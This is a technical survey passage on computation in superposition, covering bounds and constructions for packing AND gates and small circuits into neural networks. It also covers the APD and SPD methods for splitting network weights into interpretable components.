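Sharing neurons through superposition can greatly reduce the number of neurons a network needs, but it does little to reduce the number of bits needed to specify the weights. In a network with one neuron per AND, each neuron needs only two incoming connections. With 1,000 inputs, specifying those two connections takes about 19 bits, so 1,000 outputs take about 19,000 bits, which is only about 2.2 times the lower limit of 8,530. This supports Adler and Shavit's conclusion that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network can compute.

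### A construction close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe how to build a network that computes any list of m′ ANDs when at most two inputs are active. The network has a constant number of layers and a width of order √m′ log m′, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √log m′. Measured in features instead of neurons, the gap is one logarithmic factor, which Borobia and colleagues list as unresolved.

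In this construction each feature has a codeword, a random set of neurons that switch on when the feature is active. Each codeword contains on the order of log m′ neurons. To read a feature, the network averages the neurons in its codeword. The average is 1 for an active feature. An inactive feature gets a small false reading if its codeword shares neurons with the codeword of an active one.

The network turns the codewords of the inputs into codewords of the outputs in four steps:

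1. Read every input feature from its codeword.
2. For each requested AND, pick a new random set of neurons and connect both of its inputs to all of them. With a bias of −1, these neurons switch on only if both inputs are active.
3. Average the neurons in each set to get the value of each AND.
4. Give each AND a fresh codeword and switch on its neurons if the AND is true.

No ReLU comes between steps 1 and 2, so the designer can multiply their matrices into a single n × n matrix. The same goes for steps 3 and 4. The long lists of separate feature values exist only in the design, not in the finished network.

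This routing fails for inputs that many of the ANDs use. With a million outputs, 20,000 neurons and sets of about 20 neurons, an input that belongs to 30 ANDs connects to about 590 neurons. Two unrelated inputs of this kind share about 18 neurons, which switch on even though no requested AND is true. If each input belongs to 300 ANDs, about 1,300 neurons switch on by accident.

Adler and Shavit therefore sort the inputs by the number of outputs they influence. An input is light if it influences at most m′^(1/4) outputs, which is about 32 in this example, and heavy if it influences more. They then split the list of ANDs into parts that use separate neurons:

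- **Two light inputs.** The network uses the routing described above.
- **Two heavy inputs.** Each input gets one large random set of neurons, regardless of its partners, as in universal AND. This works here because there cannot be many heavy inputs, at most about 63,000 in the example.
- **One light and one heavy input.** The heavy input again gets a large random set, and the light input connects only to some of the neurons in the sets of its heavy partners.

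The last part needs a safeguard for inputs that influence more than √m′ outputs. Each such input connects to a constant fraction of the neurons, so two of them active at once would switch on neurons throughout the layer. One more neuron detects this and forces all outputs of that part to 0. The network still computes every AND, because the part for two heavy inputs handles that pair.

After step 4, every neuron should be close to 0 or 1. Two more ReLU steps remove the remaining error. If x is a neuron's value, the network computes y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). The result is exactly 0 if x was at most 1/4 and exactly 1 if it was at least 3/4. The next list of ANDs therefore starts from exact values, so errors do not accumulate over any number of blocks. The random sets may turn out badly, but the designer can test each block on every pair of active inputs and draw new sets if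 it fails, so the risk of a bad draw does not accumulate with depth either.

The formula for the width omits constants that matter at realistic sizes. Let L be the number of neurons in a codeword or set. A neuron in step 2 reads about 2m′L/n inputs, and when two features are active, the average false reading of an inactive one is about 2L/n. These false readings add up to

4m′L²/n²

With a million outputs and L = 20, the total doesn't fall to 1/4 until the network has 80,000 neurons. Some neurons receive more than the average, so a working network would have to be wider than that. A width of 80,000 is more than 50 times the floor of 1,520, but about a twelfth of the width needed to give each AND its own neuron.

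The same formula helps explain why this design can handle nearly n² features, while the deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues reach only about n^1.5 features per layer. The length of the codewords probably matters more than the thresholding after each stage, to which Borobia and colleagues attribute the higher figure. Thresholding cannot be the whole difference, because Hänni and colleagues also round their values between layers. In universal AND, any two inputs must share neurons, so each input must connect to at least about √n neurons. If the designer knows which pairs are needed, only those pairs have to share neurons, and most codewords can be much shorter. Shorter codewords overlap less, and the false readings fall with the square of L.

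Adler and Shavit's construction is close to the limit only when very few features are active at once. For k active inputs, they make many copies of the network and assign the inputs to them at random, so that for every pair of active inputs, some copy contains those two and no other active input. This multiplies the width by about k·2^k·log m. For ten active inputs, k·2^k alone is about 10,000. The width that Hänni and colleagues claim for deep circuits grows only with k².

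### Why universal AND can use fewer neurons

Universal AND appears to break the limit. A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs. The counting formula gives a minimum of about 1.5 million neurons for that many outputs, with one matrix of 8-bit weights. But the widths in the paper by Hänni and colleagues are √m and m^(2/3) for m inputs, or roughly 1,000 and 10,000 neurons for a million inputs, before logarithmic factors.

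There is no contradiction, because universal AND is a single function that always includes every pair, so the weights do not have to record which pairs someone requested. In the earlier example of 100 inputs and 400 neurons, the layer has 40,000 possible connections, each either present or absent, so its weights contain at most 40,000 bits. Specifying an order for its 4,950 outputs takes about 53,600 bits, which is more than the layer can hold. The order is instead in the readouts, and swapping two of them swaps two outputs without changing any weight in the layer. Hänni and colleagues leave the readouts out of the network's size, whereas Adler and Shavit fix them in advance, so the weights must encode the order.

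The order of the outputs rarely matters, so Adler and Shavit also consider networks that only have to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order. With 1,000 inputs, choosing 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs takes about 10,400 bits, so the floor is still substantial. But choosing all 499,500 pairs takes no bits, because there is only one way to do it. When mistakes are allowed, their proof gives a floor of order m′ bits, without the logarithm, and only for lists that contain at most half of all pairs.

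Hänni and colleagues accept approximate outputs, while Adler and Shavit require exact ones. Shi and colleagues point out that this does not explain the difference between the two results, because rounding the approximate outputs to 0 or 1 makes them exact.

The published widths are easier to compare when all are written in terms of the number of outputs. The widths in the table assume a fixed number of active features, and those from Hänni and colleagues, in the second and third rows, omit logarithmic factors.

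| Task | Source | Can the list of outputs vary? | Width for m′ outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs, each input on its own axis | Hänni and colleagues | No | a power of log m′ |
| All pairwise ANDs, inputs in superposition | Hänni and colleagues | No | m′^(1/4) or m′^(1/3) |
| Any sparse circuit with m′ gates per layer | Hänni and colleagues | Yes | m′^(2/3) |
| Any list of m′ ANDs, construction | Adler and Shavit | Yes | √m′ log m′ |
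| Any list of m′ ANDs, lower limit | Adler and Shavit | Yes | √(m′ log m′) |

Only the widths for a fixed set of outputs lie below the limit, while those for deep circuits, whose gates a designer can choose freely, lie above it. The proofs behind some of these widths are incomplete, but the *Lay Introduction* states that Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the co-authors, proved all of the group's results rigorously.

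### Depth, precision and trained models

The minimum width also depends on the number of layers and the precision of the weights. A network with D square matrices of width n and b bits per weight has Dbn² bits. For 1,000 outputs, one matrix of 8-bit weights needs a width of at least 33, while ten such matrices need a width of about 11. One matrix of 16-bit weights needs about 24. If precision were unlimited, a single weight could contain all 8,530 bits needed, and counting bits would place no limit on the width. The estimate of n²/log n features assumes a constant number of layers and a constant number of bits per weight.

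Adler and Shavit see the result as a limit on how far one can compress a model without losing expressive power, whether by deleting weights or by training a smaller model to imitate it. Shi and colleagues caution that this requires showing that the model's task meets the assumptions of the proof. A trained language model computes one particular function, and the theorem does not determine how small a network for one function can be. Such a model may have a much smaller equivalent, even if shrinking its architecture would make some other functions impossible to learn.

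Adler and Shavit sketch a way to apply the counting argument to language models, with the training text determining which function the model computes. If every random shuffle of a text of r words led to a clearly different trained model, the weights would need at least about r log r bits. They do not prove that this happens, and it is doubtful because a random shuffle leaves little to learn except word frequencies, which are the same in every shuffle. The models would differ substantially only if they memorized their own shuffled texts.

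## Fitting many small circuits into one network, 2024 and 2025

An AND gate is about the simplest thing a network can compute, while the computations that interpretability researchers hope to find in trained networks, such as looking up a fact, probably take several neurons over several layers. Researchers call the part of a network that does such a computation a circuit. In Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the work on ANDs to circuits of any kind. They combine T small networks that do unrelated tasks into one larger network that does all of the tasks, provided that any one input uses at most k of the small networks.

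If every circuit gets its own neurons, a network of width n has room for n/d circuits of width d. Bushnaq and Mendel's main claim is that if circuits share neurons, the large network needs about k times as many parameters as all the circuits combined, up to logarithmic factors. A circuit of width d has d² weights per layer and the large network has n², so about n²/(kd²) circuits should fit. Adler and Shavit's counting argument, applied to the circuits' weights, implies that no construction could fit many more than n²/d² circuits.

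### The fault in the first version

The 2024 construction uses a residual stream, a list of numbers that all the layers share, as in language models. Each layer reads from the stream through an input matrix, applies its ReLUs, and adds the results back through an output matrix. Each circuit has its own random set of directions in the stream, and each of its neurons corresponds to about log n neurons of the large network. Both matrices are sums with one term per circuit. A circuit's term in the output matrix averages the large network's neurons that correspond to each circuit neuron, applies the circuit's output weights, and writes the result to the circuit's directions in the stream.

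The term for an inactive circuit should write nothing, but the circuit shares some neurons with active circuits, so its averages are slightly off zero. There is no ReLU between the averaging and the stream to remove this error. Bushnaq and Mendel had calculated that the error becomes negligible for any single circuit in a wide network, but all T circuits write to the stream, and the next layer reads the sum of their errors. Linda Linsefors redid the calculation and got the same noise for one layer, but found that it grows far too much from layer to layer. A note added to Apollo Research's post in August 2025 says that some of its mathematics was wrong, though the broad conclusions changed little.

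### How the corrected version assigns neurons

Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected version in 2025. It has no residual stream. The large network and the circuits are plain stacks of layers, equally deep, with widths n and d. Neurons are assigned to circuits as follows:

1. Divide the n neurons of a layer into d blocks. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit, which are often active together, therefore never overlap.
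2. Give each circuit neuron S neurons in its block, spaced at equal distances. The distances are chosen by their prime factors, so that two circuits never share more than one neuron in a block. With S = 3, for example, one circuit could use neurons 0, 5 and 10 and another 0, 7 and 14.
3. Shuffle the assignment from one layer to the next, so that the same circuits do not keep interfering with each other.

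For each circuit, the weight matrix between two layers averages each group of S neurons to read the circuit's values, multiplies those values by the circuit's own d × d weights, and copies each result to S neurons in the next layer. The ReLU comes right after the copying, so it can remove noise before the next weight matrix reads the values.

This works only if all the neurons of an inactive circuit are at zero and stay there when the circuit's inputs contain small errors. Two extra neurons that act as a switch can give this tolerance to a circuit that lacks it. The calculation also assumes that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

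### Where the noise comes from

Take one active and one inactive circuit. The chance that they share a neuron in a given block is about S² divided by the block size n/d, or dS²/n. If they do, the inactive circuit's average picks up 1/S of the active circuit's value. Relative to the squared signal, the mean squared leak is therefore

(dS²/n) × (1/S²) = d/n

and with k active circuits it is kd/n.

The leak does its damage one layer later. An inactive circuit's weights are still part of the matrix, so the network multiplies the leak by them and sends the result to that circuit's neurons in the next layer. Most of those neurons serve only inactive circuits, and the ReLU keeps them at zero. A few also serve an active circuit. They have to let its signal through, and the noise comes through with it. Each inactive circuit adds about (d/n) × (kd/n) to the squared error of an active one, so all T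 together add

kTd²/n²

Each later layer adds about the same amount of squared error to an active circuit, so the total grows in proportion to depth. The noise in inactive circuits doesn't build up, because the ReLU removes it at each layer. Otherwise, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Td/n), which is more than 1 whenever the circuits have to share neurons.

The problem mostly doesn't affect the first layer, because the designer can place the inputs exactly where that layer needs them. The largest source of error appears only in the second layer, so a toy network with a single layer of neurons does not have it.

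### The limit on the number of circuits

The expression kTd²/n² is a typical-case estimate, a mean square over circuits that assumes the leaks are independent. The corrected version adds two worst-case estimates, of different quality, for a guarantee on every input.

One is a strict bound. In the worst case, an inactive circuit shares a neuron with every active circuit, and its leak is k/S of the signal. The leak can't be larger, because no two circuits share more than one neuron per block. For the leak to be small, S has to be well above k.

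The other is a statistical guess about the largest error in an active circuit. There are at most about Tᵏ ways to choose which k circuits are active. If the errors behave like that many independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest squared error exceeds the typical one by a factor of order k log T. The quantity that must stay small is then

k²T log T · d²/n²

which gives a limit of about T = n²/(k²d²), up to logarithms. One factor of k comes from the number of circuits that leak, and the other from the number of possible inputs. The draws are not really independent, because one assignment of neurons serves all inputs. This is the weakest step in the derivation.

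The strict bound on leaks gives the same limit without statistics. A block has about (n/d)²/2 pairs of neurons, each circuit uses S(S − 1)/2 of them, and no two circuits may use the same pair. So at most about n²/(S²d²) circuits can fit, and S must exceed k. This argument covers only designs in which two circuits share at most one neuron per block, so other designs might do better.

Linsefors and Bushnaq compare their limit with the number of d-dimensional features that the same layer could store. They take the storage figure from *Some costs of superposition*, an earlier post by Linsefors. It puts the overlap between any two of m stored directions at √(8 ln m/n), and assumes that the interference from several active features adds up like a random walk. The noise then stays below the signal as long as fewer than n/(8 ln m) features are active. With T circuits of width d there are Td values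 to store, of which kd are active, so

T < (1/d)·e^(n/(8kd))

This estimate also combines worst-case and typical assumptions. It uses an upper bound on the overlap between directions, although random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√n, and a random-walk sum that describes typical inputs. Garg and colleagues showed that a linear readout would need more width if it had to work on every input.

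The table below applies these formulas to circuits of width 10, with 5 circuits active at once. All figures omit constant factors, and errors are relative to a signal of size 1.

| Number of circuits | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit has its own neurons: n/d | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Ceiling from counting parameters: n²/d² | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Limit of the construction: n²/(k²d²) | 40,000 | 400 million |
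| Typical error of 0.1 in the second layer | 2,000 | 20 million |
| Largest error of 0.1 in the second layer | about 90 | about 320,000 |
| Storage only, no computation | 7 billion | about 10^1085 |

Multiplying the width by 100 multiplies the limit on circuits by 10,000, while the storage limit becomes astronomically large. But a network at the limit of 40,000 circuits is already failing, because the pair count then allows S to be at most 5, which makes the worst leak into an inactive circuit as large as the signal. If the typical error in the second layer has to be about a tenth of the signal, sharing neurons only doubles the number of circuits at a width of 10,000. If the largest error has to be that small, sharing fits fewer circuits at that width than giving each circuit its own neurons, and it starts to fit more only at a width of roughly 250,000.

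### A test with hand-coded rotations

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested the construction by setting a network's weights by hand. Each circuit holds a switch and a vector of two numbers. If the switch is 1, every layer rotates the vector by an angle specific to that circuit, and if the switch is 0, the output is zero. Rotations alone would not have worked, because they preserve the size of small errors instead of removing them. Two of the circuit's four neurons implement the switch as a step function that ignores errors below 1/4.

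The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits, with S = 6. Giving each circuit its own neurons would have taken 2,228. The average circuit did better than guessing the mean for four of the five rotations when one circuit was active, and for three when two or three were active. All 557 circuits did better than guessing the mean for only two rotations when one was active, and for only one rotation when two were active. When three were active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation.

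The error formula in *Rotations in Superposition* matched the measured error while errors were small, but then underestimated it. With one active circuit, the formula predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error had by then reached at least 1, which is no better than guessing. The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. When noise does switch one on, that neuron lets through more noise, which switches on more neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure".

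In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers said the theory works when T(d/n)² is below 0.004. For circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, that sets a limit of 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. At a width of 10,000, the limit would be 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing, but nobody has run that test. Extra layers that only clean up noise might help too. However, they would have to round values to a fixed set, as the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues do, which is difficult here because a rotated vector can take any direction.

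The researchers also had to change the theory after the test. All the circuits have the same kind of switch, so their weights are correlated after all, and the construction needed an extra term to deal with this. The researchers also added a condition they had overlooked, that an active circuit must not amplify errors relative to its signal. A deep circuit that does can turn a tiny error into a large one.

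If independent circuits take up this much of a network, it is puzzling that language models can store so many facts. The researchers speculate that many of these facts are not independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so one group of neurons could look up both. The limit on T applies only to circuits whose outputs the network has to keep separate.

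### Exactly one active circuit, with no error

Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) avoids noise altogether by allowing exactly one circuit to be active. It divides n neurons into n/d blocks of size d and identifies each circuit by an ordered pair of blocks (i, j). This gives n²/d² circuits, which equals the upper limit obtained by counting the parameters of an n × n matrix.

The input consists of the circuit's d input values and codes for i and j, which occupy some extra neurons. The values start in block i. The connections from block i to block j contain the weights of the circuit's first layer, and the code for j sends a large negative input to every other block, so the ReLUs there output zero. In the next layer, the values return from j to i through the weights of the circuit's second layer, and the code for i switches off the other blocks. The values alternate between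 the two blocks until the circuit is finished. Loading the input and unloading the output take two additional layers.

The codes are cheap. The code for the sending block also supplies the circuit's biases and needs one neuron per block. The code for the receiving block only has to silence the others, so a binary number is enough. The two codes swap formats after every layer. The total width is

n + n/d + ⌈log₂(n/d)⌉

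where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 1,024 and d = 8 there are 128 blocks and 16,384 circuits, and the width is 1,159. Separate neurons for every circuit would take 131,072. The weights and biases of the circuits make up about 88% of the parameters in each middle layer, so there is little left to save. Gibson tested this number of circuits on a slightly wider version that does not use binary codes. The test covered only one layer, but each layer's output has the same format as its input, so further layers should work in the same way.

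Allowing only one circuit removes the factor k² and the logarithms, and the count is exact for networks of ordinary size. The circuits also don't need to tolerate noise. This was the aim, because networks can greatly amplify small errors, which makes it hard to derive concrete sizes from estimates that allow noise between layers.

The method fails when two circuits are active. If (i, j) and (i′, j′) are both active and j and j′ differ, the code for j switches off block j′ and the code for j′ switches off block j, so both circuits lose their values. Even if both blocks could stay on, block j would also receive the values from block i′, through weights that belong to a third circuit, (i′, j). The input also has to include the address of the right circuit, which a real network would usually have to compute. A more general weakness of such tasks came up in the discussion below Gibson's post.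 The embedding that prepares the inputs does not count towards the size of the network, so a designer could hide information about the circuits in it. The readouts in universal AND are not counted either, which leaves a similar loophole.

### The circuits' weights add up

In the corrected construction, every weight matrix after the first is a sum with one term per circuit:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T

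Here w is the circuit's own d × d weight matrix, U averages the circuit's neurons in the previous layer, and E copies the results to the circuit's neurons in the next layer. This decomposition follows from the design, since the network handles each circuit separately up to the ReLU. Each term has rank at most d, so it can be split further into a sum of at most d rank-one matrices.

The circuits share weights much less than they share neurons. With the sizes from the rotation test, a neuron belongs to about 13 circuits on average and a weight to about 0.33, so most weights belong to one circuit or none. Even at the limit on T, the average is about one circuit per weight. In Gibson's construction, no two circuits share any of their main weights, although they share all the neurons.

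Bushnaq and Mendel concluded from the 2024 version that there is "no superposition in parameter space". In their construction, the large network can't carry out more separate operations than it has parameters. They suggested that the circuits might therefore be recoverable from the weights, and Apollo Research was already working on a method.

Any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the sum alone doesn't determine its terms. A method needs another criterion, such as that only a few terms should matter on any one input. It is also disputed whether the weights of trained networks add up this way. The hand-coded rotation network already departs from the simple formula. To handle the switches that all circuits share, it adds a correction to its weights that makes the interference between circuits average to zero, and this correction belongs to no single circuit.

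## Splitting weights into parts: the methods of 2025

In January 2025, Apollo Research published Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, or APD (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*). A network's weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and APD looks for a sum in which the network needs only a few terms on any one input. Two related methods followed by June. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) pursues the same goal with a mostly different procedure, and Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) splits gradients instead of weights. All three could recover the features in small networks that only store features, which is much easier than separating computations that share neurons.

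### What makes a good split

A component in APD is a complete set of weights for the network, though most of them may be zero. Braun and colleagues want the components to add up to the original weights (faithfulness). They also want the network to need as few components as possible on any one input (minimality), and each component to have weight matrices that are low in rank and lie in few layers (simplicity). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span.

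Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights for this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but ideally the decomposition puts them all in one component. Deleting that component should change the network's output only on inputs that require the fact.

The three properties come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best one. To describe what the network does on one input, we list the components it needs. If there are C components, naming one takes log₂ C bits. Stating how much it matters takes another α bits for each unit of its rank. The total length is the sum, over the needed components, of

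α · rank + log₂ C

Elhage and colleagues' toy model with five features and two dimensions illustrates this. Its weight matrix W has one row per hidden neuron and one column per feature. The table compares four ways of splitting W when one feature is active and α is 8 bits.

| How to split W | Components needed | Rank of each | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it whole | 1 | 2 | 16 bits |
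| One component per neuron | 2 | 1 | 18 bits |
| One component per weight | 2 | 1 | 22.6 bits |
| One component per feature | 1 | 1 | 10.3 bits |

All four splits add up to W, but splitting by feature gives the shortest description. If α were below about 2.3 bits, leaving the matrix whole would give a shorter one. So α sets how finely the method divides the network, and the researcher has to choose it.

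Standard matrix factorizations can't split the weights by feature. Singular value decomposition, for example, returns at most as many parts as the rank of the matrix, which is two here.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

APD keeps the original network fixed and trains the components. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original network on an input x and compute the gradient of each output, which tells us how fast that output would change with each weight.
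2. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters on this input. The estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Add up the k components with the largest attributions and drop the rest.
4. Run the network with this sum as its weights and compare its output with the original output.
5. Adjust the components to reduce the total of three losses.

If the network has d outputs f₁ to f_d, the attribution of component P_c is

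A_c(x) = √( (1/d) · Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · P_c)² )

The dot means multiplying each weight in P_c by the matching entry of the gradient and adding the products. The sum is a first-order estimate of how much one output would change if P_c were removed. The formula combines the estimates for all outputs into one number.

The three losses correspond to the three properties. Let θ stand for all the original weights and κ for the sum of the selected components. Then

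faithfulness loss = ‖θ − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C)‖²

minimality loss = D( f(x; θ), f(x; κ) )

simplicity loss = Σ |λ|ᵖ

total loss = faithfulness loss + β · minimality loss + α · simplicity loss

D measures the distance between two outputs, for example as the mean squared error. The sum in the simplicity loss runs over the singular values λ of every matrix in the selected components. A matrix has as many nonzero singular values as its rank, so fewer of them means a simpler component. Gradient descent can't minimize the rank directly, because the rank changes in jumps, but summing the singular values raised to a power p below 1 gives a usable substitute. With p = 1/2, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 adds 1 to the sum, whereas one with 1/2 and 1/2 adds about 1.41.

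In practice, Braun and colleagues select the largest attributions across a whole batch of inputs, so k is only an average, and some inputs can use more components than others. They keep the biases together as one extra component that is always active. In some experiments they also require certain hidden activations to match those of the original network, since the selected components might otherwise produce the right output through different computations. They don't require every hidden activation to match, because Hänni and colleagues predict that unused mechanisms leave noise in the hidden layers until the ReLUs remove it. How many hidden activations should match is an open question.

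### The faults of APD

APD uses a lot of memory because every component is as large as the network itself. Under Bushnaq and Mendel's theory, a network can have about as many separate mechanisms as it has weights, so in the worst case the memory grows with the square of the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, APD would have to store about a trillion numbers.

The method is also hard to tune, mainly because the researcher has to guess k, the average number of components active per input. In one test network, each of 100 input features was active 1% of the time, so the average input had one active feature and k = 1 seemed natural. But this allows a batch of 256 inputs exactly 256 active components, and by chance about half of all batches contain more than 256 active features. As a result, training put two features into some components. Raising k to 1.28 allowed each batch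 about 328 components, which is nearly always enough. Most batches then had components to spare, and training spread some features over several of them. Without knowing how many mechanisms are active on a typical input, a researcher can't easily tell which of these errors a decomposition contains.

Attributions add further error because they use the effect of a tiny change to estimate the effect of removing a whole component. The toy model of superposition uses a feature's column w twice, to store the feature and to read it. If the feature has the value x and we ignore the bias, removing w lowers the output by |w|²x, but the first-order estimate is twice as large. An error that affects all components equally doesn't change their ranking. In larger networks, however, a component can matter a lot even when the gradient is close to zero, for example when a softmax (the function that turns scores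 into proportions) is already near its limit.

The simplicity loss also tends to make components too small. It is meant to fall when a component has fewer nonzero singular values, but it also falls when the existing ones shrink. With p = 1/2, making a rank-one component 10% smaller reduces its penalty by about 5%. The components must still add up to the original weights, so the missing part has to go into other components, where it doesn't belong, and shrinkage therefore causes some of the mixing.

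Braun and colleagues also tried APD on a two-layer network they had wired by hand. It computes four functions, each with its own ten neurons, so the correct decomposition has four components that share no neurons. Small changes in the settings still led to very different results. In the run they present, which they describe as cherry-picked, most of each component belongs to one function, but some components have nonzero weights where the original network's weights are zero. One possible cause is that APD counts rank separately in each layer, which penalizes a component more if it extends over several layers.

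### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both the attributions and the choice of k. They also made the pieces much smaller. SPD splits each weight matrix W of the network into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent computes one number, h = V · a, from the incoming activations a, and outputs h times the vector U. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a subcomponent has 2,000 parameters, compared with a million for an unrestricted component. There can be more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, which is essential if features are in superposition.

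Rank-one pieces are as simple as a matrix can be, so SPD needs no simplicity loss. But using them means that SPD splits a mechanism with a higher rank, or one that extends over several layers, into several subcomponents. Someone then has to group the subcomponents that are always active together. The groups are easy to see in the toy models, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not provide a general way to find them.

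In place of attributions, SPD learns a causal importance g for each subcomponent on each input. This is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how far the network needs the subcomponent. A small separate network, usually with 16 hidden neurons, predicts g from h, the number that the subcomponent reads. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random factor, called a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full size, one with g = 0.95 loses at most 5% of it, and one with g = 0 can keep any share of it. The network with these masked weights, W′, should still give the original output whatever values r takes.

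SPD minimizes a weighted sum of four losses. Faithfulness is again the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, now averaged over all weights. The others are

reconstruction loss = D( f(x; W′), f(x; W) )

layerwise reconstruction loss = the same distance with only one matrix masked, averaged over the matrices

importance loss = Σ gᵖ

The layerwise loss has almost the same optimum as the full reconstruction loss, but it is less noisy because most of the network remains intact. One random draw of the masks per training step was enough.

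The losses push the importances in opposite directions. If every g were 1, reconstruction would be perfect because nothing would be removed, but the importance loss would be at its maximum. Lowering every g to 0 would eliminate that loss but ruin the output. Training should therefore raise g only where removing a subcomponent would damage the output.

This arrangement avoids shrinkage because the penalty applies to g, not to the size of the weights. If the penalty lowers the importance of a needed subcomponent from 1 to 0.95, this has little effect, since the mask then varies between 0.95 and 1 and the weights stay the same. Splitting a subcomponent in two also has no advantage. Both halves would still be needed, so each would have an importance near 1 and the importance loss would roughly double.

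Training should also be more stable. In APD, a component outside the top k gets no correction from the minimality loss, even if the attributions wrongly excluded it. In SPD, an unneeded subcomponent usually remains partly switched on, so training can correct it. The researcher still has to choose how heavily to weight the importance loss, but Bushnaq and colleagues found SPD much less sensitive to this setting than APD is to k.

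A weakness is that the importance function takes only h as input. In the toy model of superposition, each input feature has its own axis, so h for a correct subcomponent is the value of its feature (up to scale), and its importance is easy to predict. Deeper in a network, h would also contain interference from other features. A subcomponent's importance may also depend on what later layers do, which can't be inferred from h. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest giving the function more information about the rest of the network.

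### Why remove parts at random?

APD tests a set of unneeded components by removing all of them entirely. Errors that cancel each other can pass this test. Suppose two subcomponents contribute +5 and −5 to an output that neither should affect. The output is correct whether both are kept or both are removed. SPD instead keeps random shares r₁ and r₂ of them, so the error is 5(r₁ − r₂). If the shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is 25/6, or about 4.2, and SPD's reconstruction loss detects the problem.

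Braun and colleagues had already described a more extreme case. Take C networks P′₁ to P′_C, each an expert in one of the original network's tasks but built in a completely different way. Then shift all of them by the same amount:

P_c = P′_c + (θ − (P′₁ + … + P′_C)) / C

These components add up exactly to the original weights θ. If C is large and the experts' weights roughly average to zero, the shift is tiny and each component can still do its task alone. The decomposition then passes the test in which we remove all the other components, but we learn nothing from it about how the original network works.

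Partial removal exposes it. Keep one component P_c whole and half of every other component. The others add up to θ − P_c, so the network's weights are now

P_c + (θ − P_c)/2 = (P_c + θ)/2

This is the average of two unrelated networks, which would normally work very badly. Braun and colleagues therefore defined an unneeded component as one that we can remove partly or wholly, in combination with any others, without changing the output. They couldn't check every combination, so they relied on attributions instead. Random removal was at first only a way to check finished decompositions. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, then suggested using it in training.

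Random masks are still a fairly weak test. Suppose there are 100 unneeded subcomponents, half of which add 0.1 to an output and half of which subtract 0.1. Random masks typically produce an error of only about 0.3, because most of the contributions cancel. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones would produce an error of 5. Random sampling would almost never produce that combination, but a method from 2026 deliberately searches for such harmful masks.

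We also shouldn't expect the error to reach zero, because mechanisms that share neurons interfere slightly even when they are inactive. Removing an unneeded one can therefore change the output a little. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend estimating this noise and accepting a reconstruction loss no larger than the noise could cause.

### Results on the toy model of superposition

Both methods have worked best on the model from Elhage and colleagues that stores features and reads them back. The correct decomposition has one component per column of W, because the network uses a column only when the matching feature is active. The tests used models with 5 features in 2 dimensions and with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

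They measured success with two scores. For each column of W, they found the component whose matching column was closest to it in direction. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two columns, averaged over all columns of W, so it is 1 if every direction is exactly right. The length ratio is the recovered column's length divided by the original's, so a value below 1 means the column shrank. Bushnaq and colleagues also added to both models a hidden layer that only copies the stored activations.

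| Model | Method | Similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, added layer | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, added layer | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

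APD's directions are off by only about 4 or 5 degrees, but its columns are 7% to 11% too short. SPD's directions are correct to three decimal places, and its lengths are correct to within about 3%. The smaller model was especially difficult for APD, probably because five features interfere heavily in two dimensions. To get APD's result on that model, Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the components instead of the original network, which did not help elsewhere.

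The scores don't measure whether a component contains only one feature. A decomposition that put all of W into one component and left the others empty would score a perfect 1 on both. For APD, the better evidence is a plot of the smaller model's components, which shows one feature in each. The scores mean more for SPD because its subcomponents are rank-one matrices. All the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along the same line, so five different directions require at least five subcomponents. In the smaller model, SPD had 20 subcomponents available and used five, leaving the other 15 close to zero.

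The added layer tests an advantage that Braun and colleagues claimed for splitting weights. Sparse autoencoders and related tools, which split activations, tend to find more and finer features the more they are allowed to use. They could keep adding features indefinitely, even for a layer that only copies its input. Splitting weights should prevent this, because the parts have to add up to the original weight matrix.

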